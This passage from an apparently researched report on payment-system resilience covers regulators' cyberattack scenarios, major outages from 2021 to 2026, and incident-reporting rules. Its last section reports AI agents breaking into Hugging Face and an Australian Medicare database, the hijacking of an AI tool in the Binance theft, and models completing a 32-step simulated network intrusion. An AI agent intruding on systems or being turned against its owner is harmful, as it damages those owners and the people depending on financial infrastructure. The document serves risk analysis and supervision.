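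**Hypothetical attacks.** CPMI-IOSCO include seven short invented scenarios, without probabilities, that operators can adapt for their own exercises. Two, the altered settlement priorities and the broken digital signatures, came up earlier. In another, criminals attack a clearinghouse and securities depository at midday, using deepfake videos of executives and malware that an insider may have planted at a subcontractor. Margin calculations go wrong, and data corruption makes a restart within two hours impossible.

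In a fourth scenario, an insider disables the checks on end-of-day settlement and falsifies the logs to hide it. The regulators want proof that the data are sound before they allow a restart, but no reliable trail exists. In a fifth, ransomware locks the main systems and their connected backups at the start of the end-of-day run. Only offline copies survive, and an outage of several days is inevitable.

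The last two scenarios involve disruptions at banks and their suppliers. In the first, the largest bank in a payment system stops sending payments for four hours in the afternoon, and other banks stop paying it two hours before closing. In the second, an attack on a company that processes data for the five largest banks has the same effect on all five at once. The payment system's infrastructure is undamaged in both, so its two-hour restart target offers no protection.

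None of the five attacks on infrastructures ends with a safe restart within two hours. In the ransomware case, the infrastructure also misses the end-of-day deadline, which Principle 17 applies "even in case of extreme circumstances". By calling such an attack plausible, the committees concede that this stricter requirement may not be met either.

### Should the target stay?

The standard-setters expect operators to miss the standard, which could mean that they set it badly or, more worryingly, that payment systems have a weakness that spending on backups does not remove. Operators have paid for second sites for decades, but a second site cannot restore trust in corrupted data. Restoring that trust takes evidence from hundreds of banks and suppliers, so even an operator with excellent staff cannot promise how long it will take. Meanwhile, the economy has no other system of similar capacity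 to use.

A longer limit would not help much. In the main version of the example, even six hours would have been too short. When data is corrupted, the right limit depends on when somebody notices the problem, which no regulator can know in advance. A longer limit would also reduce the pressure on operators to recover quickly from failures that leave the records intact, such as a broken server or a lost connection. Those failures can also last longer than two hours, as T2's did in February 2025, and the pressure to fix them quickly does not harm the data.

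A fixed time limit also makes operators spend money on backup that they might otherwise keep, since much of the cost of an outage falls on the banks and their customers. "As soon as it is safe" would be a more accurate goal than two hours, but a supervisor could hardly tell an operator that its plan fell short of it. The 2022 assessors could identify the infrastructures without a plan as a serious concern because the principles gave them a standard to measure against.

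The strongest objection is that the two-hour target may push a manager into a bad decision during a crisis. At 15:45 in the example, a manager can meet the target by switching to the second site and would miss it by waiting. The 2016 guidance protects a manager who waits, but only if supervisors are known to honour it. The assessment did not encourage candour when it listed among its concerns the operators who admitted they would be late. Protiviti fears that mandated recovery times may harm the institution, its customers and the financial sector. That danger would be smaller if regulators used the two-hour target to test the backup and judged the handling of corrupted data separately, by how soon the operator detected the damage and whether the restored records were right. CPMI-IOSCO already list the average time to detect an incident and the share of successful restorations from backup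 among the optional figures for an operator to report to its board.

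## What happened in the major outages?

The best-documented stoppages of recent years began with failed hardware, faulty software or a power cut. The largest lasted more than two hours, even though records usually survive such failures, which should make recovery easier. In the most serious one, in Europe in February 2025, the operators waited hours before using their second site.

### Fedwire, 24 February 2021

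The Federal Reserve normally runs maintenance on its data centres after hours, but on 24 February 2021 an automated maintenance process started in the middle of a working day. The process disrupted all 14 of the Fed's services for banks, including Fedwire and the bulk payment system FedACH. A spokeswoman attributed the mistimed start to human error, according to Banking Dive (2021).

Accounts of the timing differ. Staff noticed the disruption at about 11:15, and The Stack reported that they resolved it at 14:17. Associated Press (2021) reported that Fedwire itself failed later, from about 12:40 to 15:15. Either way, the outage lasted between two and a half and about three hours, exceeding the two-hour target but leaving time to finish the day's payments.

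Fedwire was then carrying more than $3 trillion a day, according to ABC 17 News' *The Federal Reserve suffers widespread disruption to payment services*. If payments were spread evenly over its opening hours, a three-hour gap would have held up about $400 billion. The Fed said it had taken steps to make Fedwire more resilient, "including to the point of failure", which probably refers to recovering records up to the moment a system stops. The fourteen services probably failed together because they depended on something in common, which the maintenance process evidently affected.

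### T2 and T2S, 27 February 2025

T2S is the platform on which 24 securities depositories exchange securities for central bank money. The ECB runs both T2S and T2 with the central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain. On the morning of 27 February 2025, a hardware component in the platforms' storage system failed. T2S began having problems at 08:07 Central European Time and T2 at 10:15, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *SRB consults on operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025). Both slowed and then stopped.

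The component's spare mechanism should have taken over, but it failed at the same time. The manufacturer told the operators it had never seen this happen.

In phone calls that morning, crisis managers at the central banks wrongly blamed errors in the database that T2 and T2S share, according to the Irish Examiner's *ECB narrowly avoids payment disaster after tech issue meltdown*. The second site would have copied any such errors, so the operators delayed switching to it while they checked the data.

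Once the operators understood that the hardware was at fault, they switched to the other site. Clearstream, one of the depositories, told clients in its notice *T2S* (2025) that T2S had switched over to bypass the failed component. Services resumed after 18:00. The next day the ECB explained that it had first suspected the database and later found the problem in "an infrastructure component", according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025).

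ECB documents differ on whether T2 or T2S was down for longer. The ECB's annual report gives about 10 hours for T2 and 8 for T2S, whereas the ECB slides *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* (Körner, 2026) give 8 for T2 and 10 for T2S. The slides fit the start times better, since T2S failed two hours before T2.

TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament committee that oversees the ECB, said a hardware failure was excusable but the lack of an instant backup was not. His criticism is only partly fair, because the ECB had backups at two levels. The one inside the storage system failed with the part it protected, but the second site worked once the operators were willing to use it. Waiting was also defensible given what the crisis managers believed that morning,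 so the weak point was diagnosis. The outage was awkward for the ECB because it had recently overhauled both its payment system and its crisis management after a string of outages in 2020.

The ECB told banks to keep placing payments in the queue and kept an emergency channel open for "very critical payments", according to Metrobank's *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system*. If T2's payments normally arrive evenly between 02:30 and 18:00, about half of an average day's value, or nearly €1 trillion, would have arrived during the outage. To clear the backlog, the ECB moved the deadline for securities trades from 16:00 to 22:00 and closed both systems at midnight. This delayed the overnight payments by about six hours, according to a person familiar with the breakdown cited in a story carried by Daily Sabah. Some people also received their salaries and welfare payments late.

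Securities took longer to sort out. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, recorded a large increase in trades that failed to settle on time, including trades in currencies that T2S does not handle. The international depositories were missing cash and securities due from T2S, so their customers could not complete other trades that depended on these. On 5 March, six days after the hardware fault, Clearstream was still correcting by hand a small number of trades that T2S had settled but Clearstream's own books did not show as settled (Clearstream, 2025).

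The operators replaced the component immediately, its manufacturer issued updates to remove the vulnerability, and the ECB improved its monitoring. The ECB listed 20 actions in its review, covering monitoring, business continuity, decision-making and communication, and had completed most of them by the last quarter of 2025.

The emergency channel handled critical payments on the day, but banks had trouble pledging securities for central bank credit while T2 and T2S were both down. *Operational matters* (Körner, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the ECB had reminded banks which payments the channel would settle first. The ECB had also scheduled a six-hour trial with real payments for 11 March and required the most important banks to take part.

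Central banks cannot make late closing, the other main remedy, fully effective on their own. The ECB can keep T2 open until midnight, but some banks cannot delay their own systems to match. In June 2026, more than fifteen months after the outage, the ECB was still consulting banks on how well delayed deadlines work.

T2 still met its availability target for the year, with 99.8% against a required 99.7%. The ECB measures availability over a little more than 16 hours each business day, so the target allows about 12 hours of downtime a year, and a single eight-hour outage does not breach it.

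### Updates that broke working systems

T2's later failures had simpler causes. In November 2025, a new software release changed the format of a log to make it easier to read. The change used so much processing capacity that T2 slowed for almost five hours on 24 November, and part of the next day's settlement started more than three and a half hours late. Engineers stopped the process that evening and removed the new feature the following night.

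The ECB's T2 payment system had two outages in 2026, on 29 June and 6 July. An ECB spokesperson said a single update caused both, in a report covered by PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. Payments queued for 30 to 40 minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB’s T2 suffers second ‘incident’ as Euronext reports outage*. Both disruptions were short, but engineers evidently did not fully fix the problem after the first.

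A bad update does far more damage when thousands of organisations install it at once. CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software runs on customers' computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty configuration file that made the software try to read 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Banks in several countries, including Australia and South Africa, reported problems with payments.

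CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. But many affected computers could not start to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, and it took about a week to get 97% of the affected computers running again. Backup machines offered no protection if they ran the same software and received the same file. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

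**JPMorgan Chase.** On 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions for several hours. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reported that the bank blamed "a technical issue" and ruled out a cyberattack. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* (2026) described the fault as software-related and reported the next morning that normal processing had resumed. The bank maintained that customers still had access to their accounts and money, but *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) reported that customers complained they could not withdraw cash or get into their accounts.

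The trouble reached other banks through Zelle, which a group of large banks owns and customers use to send money to friends and family. Zelle's operator said the network was fully operational, while U.S. Bank warned its clients that Zelle payments to or from other institutions might be late. Both could be right, because payments can be late even on a working network if the bank at the other end is not processing them.

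This is the closest recent event in size to the simulated failure of a top-five American bank. The two are similar only in size, because the reports describe delayed customer payments and nothing in them suggests that JPMorgan stopped paying other banks over Fedwire. Bank of America and Citigroup had no problems with their own services that day.

### Failures at suppliers

Google's London region has three separate zones, so a customer that spreads its systems across them can survive the loss of one. On 20 October 2026, one zone lost power. Google Cloud's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

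The data centre normally draws power from two main feeds. Staff had disconnected one for repairs after a generator test on 14 October revealed problems. At 06:53, an underground cable outside the site failed and cut off the other feed. Batteries were supposed to carry the load for about five minutes while diesel generators started.

The generators never received a start signal because their controllers checked for voltage on the disconnected feed at a point before the open circuit breaker. The feed was still live there, so the controllers treated the supply as healthy even though no power could reach the building. The standby controller ran the same program and failed in the same way. Staff then tried to switch the supply remotely, but the controllers blocked the attempt, and the batteries ran out at 07:00.

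Staff switched to a standby connection, and the data halls had power again by 08:20. But Google counts the outage as lasting six hours and eight minutes, until 13:08, because the sudden loss of power had left many storage devices in an uncertain state. Engineers checked the devices first and held back services that could have made matters worse. Caution about data accounted for most of the delay, as it had in the European outage.

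The failure also spread to the two zones that still had power. Customers' systems switched over to them all at once and used up the spare capacity, so some switchovers failed. Apigee, a Google product that connects companies' software, is meant to keep three copies of its data in different zones in case one fails. A configuration error had put two copies in the zone that failed, and some customers got errors for more than seven hours.

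Customers of Lloyds, Bank of Scotland, Barclays, HSBC and Revolut were among those who reported problems during the Google Cloud outage (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). The outage disrupted card payments at Revolut (Ingham, 2026, *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD*). Revolut said that customers' money and data were safe (ABC News, 2026, *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks*). Regulators call a supplier like Google a critical third party, an outside company whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once.

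Google has corrected the controllers and run full tests of the generators, and it planned to check similar sites worldwide by mid-November. Staff at the London site now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

An outage at a smaller supplier can also cut shops off from the payment system. In February 2026, ransomware took down BridgePay, an American company that passes card payments from merchants to processors. Merchants could not take cards through BridgePay, although the shoppers' banks and the card networks were still working.

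### What the outages have in common

| Outage | Cause | Time to recover | What delayed recovery or widened the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire, 2021 | Maintenance started in business hours | About 3 hours | One process hit all 14 services |
| T2 and T2S, 2025 | Storage component and its spare failed together | About 8 and 10 hours | Wrong diagnosis held back the second site |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty security update | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about a week to repair most machines | Manual repairs |
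| BridgePay, 2026 | Ransomware | More than a day | Merchants had no quick substitute |
| Google Cloud, 2026 | Cable fault, and generators that did not start | 6 hours 8 minutes | Storage checks and overloaded zones |
| JPMorgan Chase, 2026 | "Technical issue", reportedly software | Several hours | Not public |

Backups fail repeatedly in this table, partly because outages rarely become well known when the backup works. TIPS, for example, had six brief interruptions in 2025 and recovered automatically within three minutes each time. During the Google outage, Bigtable databases with copies in other zones switched over without trouble. The well-known cases are therefore good evidence of how backups fail, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

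In several of the major outages, the spare had the same weakness as the original. Google's two controllers ran the same program, and spare computers would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers. The T2 failure differed slightly because nobody had expected the component and its spare to fail together. Spare equipment protects best against faults that affect one machine at a time. A second system built differently would have helped Google, but operators of payment systems have resisted paying for one, as the dispute over "non-similar facilities" showed.

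Maintenance and updates started or worsened most of the outages. A maintenance process caused the Fed's outage, updates caused CrowdStrike's and the later T2 failures, and a cable fault became serious for Google only because a repair had already taken the other feed out of use. Operators can reduce this risk cheaply by releasing changes in stages or postponing them at busy times. They cannot eliminate it, because systems that are never updated become easy to attack.

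### Did AI play a part?

None of the published explanations lists AI as a cause. A hardware fault caused the T2 and T2S outage, the Fed attributed its outage to human error, and Google traced the missing generators to conventional control software. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to spot attacks, but its outage came from an ordinary mismatch between a file and the program reading it.

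JPMorgan's phrase "a technical issue" is too vague to rule out any cause, and the BridgePay case is also thinly documented. The ECB's account of the November 2025 update does not cover whether engineers wrote the faulty code themselves or used an AI tool. This gap in incident reports will matter more as AI writes more of the software that banks and their suppliers use. CrowdStrike's update is the best available guide to the damage an AI agent could do with a bad change at a shared supplier, because the computers would have crashed no matter who wrote the file.

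The London power failure disrupted AI products. Google's list of affected services includes Dialogflow, which companies use to build chatbots, and an earlier version also included the service that runs customers' own AI models. A bank that had moved its customer service to a Dialogflow chatbot could have lost the chatbot and its app at the same time.

### What remains untested

The longest of the central system failures lasted about ten hours, and the operators completed the day's business by midnight. Nobody has had to run a large economy for several days without its main settlement system. In simulations, shortfalls at other banks grew mostly after the first day, so these outages did not test the period when the damage would be worst. They also left the central records largely intact, though operators in Frankfurt and elsewhere lost hours just because they feared the database was corrupted.

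Banks also had plenty of money at the time. In December 2025, euro area banks held an average of €2,463 billion at the central bank beyond what they were required to keep, more than T2 settles in a day. If their balances had been much smaller, many would have had to wait for incoming money before they could send their own payments after a restart at 18:00, as in the five-bank example, with only six hours until closing.

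The timing also helped. The outage fell on a Thursday, and Friday was the last business day of the month, when many people are paid. If the component had failed a day later, the backlog would probably have been larger, and overnight work to clear it would have run into the weekend, when T2 is closed.

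## What do incident reports show, and what do they miss?

Financial firms must file reports with supervisors after a serious incident, and these reports give a broader picture of how often systems fail than famous outages do. In June 2026, the EU's supervisors published their first count for the whole financial sector. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. The meaning of that number depends on who has to report, what counts as major and what the forms cover.

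### What EU firms must report

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required 20 types of financial firm, including banks, payment companies, clearinghouses and securities depositories, to report major technology incidents to their supervisor. Operators of payment systems do not have to report under DORA, so when the T2 payment system stopped in February 2025, the reports came from firms that could not use it. Cloud companies and other suppliers do not have to report either, although a bank can hire one to file its reports.

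The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the criteria for a major incident. The incident must affect a critical service, such as one that requires a licence. A firm must report such an incident if an intruder has broken in and could cause data losses, however small the damage. Any other incident must cross at least two of six thresholds.

| Criterion | What crosses the threshold |
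|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart of special importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements or a likely loss of important business |
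| Duration | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime in systems supporting a critical function |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business or its ability to comply with the rules |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Some of these thresholds are easy to cross. Any media coverage meets the reputation criterion, so a bank whose payment service is down for two and a quarter hours has a major incident if a newspaper reports the outage. Firms must count downtime until they have cleared the backlog and provided the delayed service in full, so a clearinghouse that restarts within the two hours allowed by Principle 17 can still exceed the two-hour threshold. Firms must also report smaller failures as one major incident if they share an apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months, and together meet the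 test.

The European Commission set the deadlines in a separate regulation. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major. The notice is also due within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident, unless classification takes longer than that. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report, with causes and costs, within a month of the intermediate one.

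### One outage under four sets of rules

Suppose a bank has its head office in Dublin and subsidiaries in London and New York, all running the same payment software. At 09:00 Irish time on Friday 16 April 2027, the software's supplier installs a faulty update and payments stop. Staff notice at 09:20. The supplier removes the update at 11:30, and the last delayed payments go out at 13:00. In Ireland, the outage affects 150,000 customers.

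Downtime passes two hours just after 11:00, and the incident has now crossed the EU thresholds for both clients and downtime. The Dublin office classifies it as major at noon and sends its first notice at 15:00. Smaller firms whose deadline falls on a weekend can usually wait until noon on the next working day, but banks cannot delay the first two reports this way.

In 2021, US federal banking regulators adopted a rule that requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its services, or is reasonably likely to. The rule as adopted does not prescribe a form for the notice. It also requires suppliers to warn their bank customers of serious disruptions that last four hours or more. This disruption lasted less than four hours.

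A second American law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting a serious cyberattack and a 24-hour limit for reporting a ransom payment. Congress assigned the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to write the rules that put these duties into effect. The Act would not cover this outage in any case, because a faulty update is not an attack.

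UK banks currently report incidents under a general duty to keep their regulator informed. The Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/2* (2026) sets 18 March 2027 as the start of a new reporting regime, shared with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. Payment companies will move to the new regime too, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* (2026). Firms will fill in a single form in three phases on one website.

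The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) requires the London subsidiary to decide whether the outage poses a risk to the stability of the UK financial sector or to its own safety and soundness, but sets no numerical thresholds. A bank could reasonably conclude that a few hours' delay on a Friday morning posed neither risk, and would then not have to report it to the PRA. It would still have to check the other authorities' thresholds.

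| Rules | What starts the clock | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Classification, noon on Friday | 16:00 on Friday | 15:00 on Monday, then 19 May |
| US 36-hour rule | The bank's determination, also at noon | Midnight at the end of Saturday | None prescribed |
| US critical infrastructure law | A serious cyberattack or ransom payment | Not required | Not required |
| UK, new regime | The bank's judgement that the outage poses a risk | Possibly none | Updates to the same form |

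The earliest of these deadlines falls three hours after the last delayed payment goes out. The reports can help supervisors learn from an outage of this length, but they arrive too late to help anyone manage it.

During the UK consultation, some firms asked for numerical thresholds like the EU's because they feared that relying on judgement would lead to over-reporting. Others wanted the decision left entirely to them. The PRA kept its judgement-based approach, arguing that the same incident can matter much more at one firm than at another. This should spare supervisors many trivial reports, but it will make the British figures harder to compare between firms, since two banks with identical outages may decide differently about whether to report them.

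The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has tried to make incident reports more alike. Its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information, 39 of which authorities can leave out. With FIRE, the Dublin, London and New York offices could describe the outage in the same terms and send one report to several authorities, but only if all of them were at the same stage of reporting. FIRE sets no common triggers or deadlines, so the three offices would still have to follow separate timetables. Adoption is voluntary. The UK regulators have aligned their definitions with FIRE, and the Board plans a workshop in 2027 to review adoption.

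### What firms reported for 2025

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 incidents involving information and communication technology (ICT), or 0.18 per firm. The Authorities are three EU bodies that coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and markets. Banks reported more than 60% of the incidents, an average of 0.57 per bank. Payment companies reported 16%, an average of 0.23 per company.

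About a third of the incidents, 1,056, had effects in another country. Around 8% of all incidents affected more than ten countries, and system or process failures caused more than two-thirds of those.

Firms attributed half of the incidents to system failures, 32% to external events, 19% to process failures and 12% to human error. These shares overlap because firms can report several causes for one incident. In 29% of cases, the problem began at a third party, such as a technology supplier, another financial firm or an infrastructure provider. The boundaries between the cause categories are loose, so a bank could plausibly classify an incident caused by a poorly tested update as a system failure, a process failure or a human error.

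Only 10% of the incidents, roughly 340, were related to cybersecurity. A third of these were attacks that flooded a service with traffic. Another 31% fell into a category that combines data theft with data alteration, although altered records are a far greater problem for a payment system that has to restart. Firms must state on the form whether an incident damaged data integrity, but the Authorities did not publish those answers.

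The form may also have caused some confusion. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025), which contains the template, the instructions for this category exclude identity theft, but the menu firms choose from includes it in the category and also lists it as a separate option.

Firms must report how long each incident lasted and how long services were down, in days, hours and minutes. Duration was one of the two main reasons incidents counted as major. But the Authorities published no averages or ranges, so the public figures don't show how many outages lasted hours and how many lasted days.

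**Customers and transactions.** Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. The Authorities say two-thirds affected fewer than 1,000 transactions, if any, but the two figures they give for this, 32% and 26%, add up to 58%. Thirty incidents, about 1%, affected more than a million transactions each. Fewer than 18% affected other financial firms.

For large-value payments, the number of transactions is a poor measure of damage. A failure that blocks 50 payments between banks can hold up more money than one that stops a million card purchases. The template has a field for the value of the affected transactions, but the published breakdown covers only their number.

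Almost 40% of the reports recorded a cost of zero, about 10% recorded less than €1,000, and another 15% left the field empty. The Authorities suspect some of the zeros are wrong, since firms should include staff time spent on the incident. A few firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. Even accurate answers would understate the total cost, because each firm reports only its own losses, not those of a customer whose salary arrived late or a bank that had to borrow.

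The Authorities also left out about 15% of the year's notified incidents, roughly 600, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. Some of these reports may simply have been late, but the excluded incidents probably include a disproportionate number of difficult cases, since firms file the final report only after finding the root cause. Automated data checks were still basic, and one firm inflated the figures for its small sector by applying the criteria differently for much of the year.

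### Do many reports mean weak systems?

According to the Authorities, these figures do not show that banks have the weakest technology in European finance. Banks and payment companies have had to report major incidents since 2018 under an earlier law, so they have more practice at it than other firms. Their customers use their services every day and quickly notice failures. Many small banks also belong to groups that share one system, so a single failure can produce dozens of reports.

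Most importantly, the total counts reports rather than failures. Reports peaked in February, when T2 failed, and in April, when Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. During the blackout, the main banks' data centres kept running on generators, but many customers had no internet connection and shops' payment terminals ran out of battery. One power failure therefore appears in the statistics as many separate incidents at banks whose own computers were working.

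The same effect weakens the Authorities' conclusion that most incidents did little harm. Suppose 50 small banks share a supplier that fails, and each has 800 affected clients. All 50 reports would fall into the group with fewer than 1,000 affected clients, although the failure affected 40,000 in total. The public figures do not show how often this happened.

The Authorities warn that a high number of incidents does not prove weakness, but they suggest that the low number of cyber incidents shows that safeguards work. Some evidence supports this. Firms must report an intrusion into critical systems even if it did little damage, so the reporting thresholds should not exclude many small intrusions. The Authorities also cite a separate survey of banks, in which the share that had suffered at least one successful attack leading to a major incident fell from 35% to 28%. But firms can report only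 the intrusions they detect, and patient attackers try to avoid detection.

The regime began in 2025, so there is no earlier count to compare with. A higher count for 2026 might mean that systems had deteriorated, or only that insurers and fund managers had become better at reporting incidents. ESMA's announcement of the results, *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), urged firms to strengthen their defences against "highly capable AI-driven tools". The 2025 data do not measure how many attackers were already using such tools.

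### What the forms leave out

Firms do not have to report near misses under EU or British rules, which require reports only of incidents that have done some harm. FIRE uses a similar definition. If a bank's AI agent prepares 400 duplicate payments and a clerk spots them before release, the bank does not have to tell its supervisor, even though other banks would benefit from knowing what it learned. The PRA told firms explicitly that they need not report potential events. The EU invites firms to report serious cyber threats voluntarily, but its form is designed mainly for attacks, with fields for the status of the threat and for technical traces of an intruder. It would not suit an agent's mistake well.

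Incident reports also leave out most short failures. In 2025, for example, TIPS recovered automatically from brief interruptions that were far below the downtime threshold. To learn how often backups work, supervisors would need reports of these recoveries as well as of failures.

If an incident began at a supplier, the EU form requires the firm to give the supplier's name and identification code in its first notice, whereas in FIRE the name is optional even in the final report. EU supervisors could therefore use the codes to find incidents that began at the same supplier. The Authorities did not publish such a grouping, so the roughly 980 incidents that began at third parties could trace back to hundreds of companies or to a few dozen.

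A supplier can sometimes file one report for all its affected clients, which reduces the duplication. But the European Commission allows this only if all the clients are in one member state and share a supervisor that has given permission. Clearinghouses, trading venues and the largest banks must always file their own. A failure at a company that serves banks across Europe will therefore produce several reports.

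Incident reports can also omit the supplier where a failure began. If a bank's software company rents computers from a cloud provider that fails, the bank may name only the software company. The EU form has no separate field for a supplier's supplier, although FIRE has a category for one. The Authorities plan to link incident reports to a register of firms' technology contracts, which should make it easier to spot failures at the suppliers that matter most.

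Neither the EU template nor FIRE has a category for AI. In the EU form, firms classify an incident as cybersecurity-related, a process failure, a system failure, an external event, payment-related or "other". None of the form's 28 detailed root causes, which range from ageing hardware to miscommunication between staff, mentions AI. The list of attack techniques includes phishing and ransomware but has no option for recording that the attacker used an AI tool. FIRE's lists of causes and origins don't include AI either.

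If the clerk in the example had missed the 400 duplicate payments, the bank could have reported the incident as "payment-related" and given the cause as a software configuration fault, a monitoring failure or, if the clerk had approved the payments, a human mistake. Any of these causes would be defensible, and the statistics would not show that an agent was involved. The bank could explain the agent's role in the free-text description of the causes, but supervisors would then have to search thousands of descriptions in many languages for something that firms were never required to mention.

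There is a reasonable case for leaving AI off the list. The existing categories describe what went wrong, such as poor testing or a missing check, which is usually what a firm needs to fix, whichever software was involved. A box marked "AI" might also produce unreliable answers, because firms have interpreted the existing boxes so differently. One firm might tick it for an agent that sent payments by itself, and another for a fraud filter that had used machine learning for ten years.

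Incident reports have no clear marker for the involvement of AI agents, so supervisors cannot tell whether such incidents are becoming more common or lasting longer than others. The lack of AI incidents in the EU figures for 2025 is also not evidence that none happened. A bank reporting an outage may not know that a supplier used an agent to write the faulty update, and no field on the form would lead it to ask.

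## How do AI-driven attacks change the risk?

In some of the largest cyber thefts in finance, attackers gained a customer's authority to pay, and the payment system carried out their orders like anyone else's. They did not stop the system or damage its records. AI has so far mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Supervisors worry most that this leaves banks and payment operators little time to repair a weakness before somebody uses it.

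### Thefts in which the payment system worked

In February 2016, thieves hacked into Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent 35 payment orders in its name, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept dollars. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million, because they came through the normal channel and looked genuine. It held the other 30 for checks, partly by luck, since a word in the receiving branch's address also appeared on a sanctions list. A bank along the route queried a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka because a name was misspelled, and that money came back. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

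The Brazilian company C&M Software connects smaller financial institutions to the central bank's systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment service. Around the end of June 2025, thieves used that connection to steal from several clients' reserve accounts. Police put the loss at one client, BMP, at R$541 million, about $100 million, and arrested a C&M employee they accused of selling his login. Customers kept their deposits because the money came from the institutions' own balances at the central bank. The central bank cut C&M off to stop the theft, which left some of its clients without Pix.

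In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea, which US prosecutors had also linked to the Bangladesh theft. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

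The Binance loss was nearly 80 times what the thieves kept from Bangladesh Bank and two and a half times the IMF's 2024 figure of $2.5 billion for extreme losses from cyber incidents (cited in Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). An exchange is a customer of the financial system and nobody settles wages through it, so even a theft this large doesn't necessarily stop other people's payments.

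Checks before payment helped in 2016, but a language model would have corrected the thieves' spelling mistake that saved $20 million. Segal argues that thieves can also turn a victim's own software against it. That risk grows as firms give the software more authority, for example by letting an agent start payments.

### What can AI models do in tests?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An intruder needs 32 steps to go from a first look at the network to full control, which would take a human about 20 hours. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) includes test results from this network. It was published by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.

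Models released at the end of 2025 completed an average of about 11 of the test's 32 steps (34%). On the same budget, the latest models in spring 2026 could complete all 32. The ESRB gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of such models.

A rise from 34% to 100% matters more here than it would on an ordinary exam, because an intruder who gets stuck after 11 steps does not control the network. A criminal using a late-2025 model would have needed an expert to complete the remaining steps. A model that can finish the attack removes that need, although the criminal still has to choose a target and turn the access into money.

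The test is a limited guide to the risk for payment systems. Taking over a simulated office network is different from altering a settlement ledger, and staff at a real bank may notice an intruder and cut the connection. The test also can't measure progress beyond Mythos, which has already reached the maximum score of 32.

Tronco reports that when Anthropic introduced a preview version of Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in September, Australian officials revealed that OpenAI agents had broken into a database of Medicare, the country's public health insurer,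 and that an OpenAI executive later apologised to the Australian parliament. Neither Hugging Face nor Medicare is a bank, but these cases are stronger evidence than a simulation that agents can break into working systems, and OpenAI has accepted responsibility.

The ESRB expects the capability to spread. It points out that developers trained these models mainly to write good code, so a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could presumably do better.

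### From weeks to hours

Regulation Tomorrow reports that the ESRB adopted a formal warning on 25 June 2026 and published it on 7 July. The ESRB had already rated systemic cyber risk "severe".

Its argument starts with how the software industry used to deal with flaws. A researcher who found one usually told the maker privately and allowed time, often 90 days, to prepare a repair, called a patch. Once the flaw became public, experts still needed days or weeks to turn it into a working attack. Banks relied on that delay to rank flaws by severity, test patches and install many of them at regular intervals.

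According to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), frontier AI models can do the attackers' part of this work in minutes or hours. They are also likely to find many more flaws, so firms will have more patches to install. Each patch can also help attackers by showing them which part of the program was weak. The report describes "unpatchable time windows", in which a firm would have to prepare, test and install a patch faster than an attacker could work out what it repairs.

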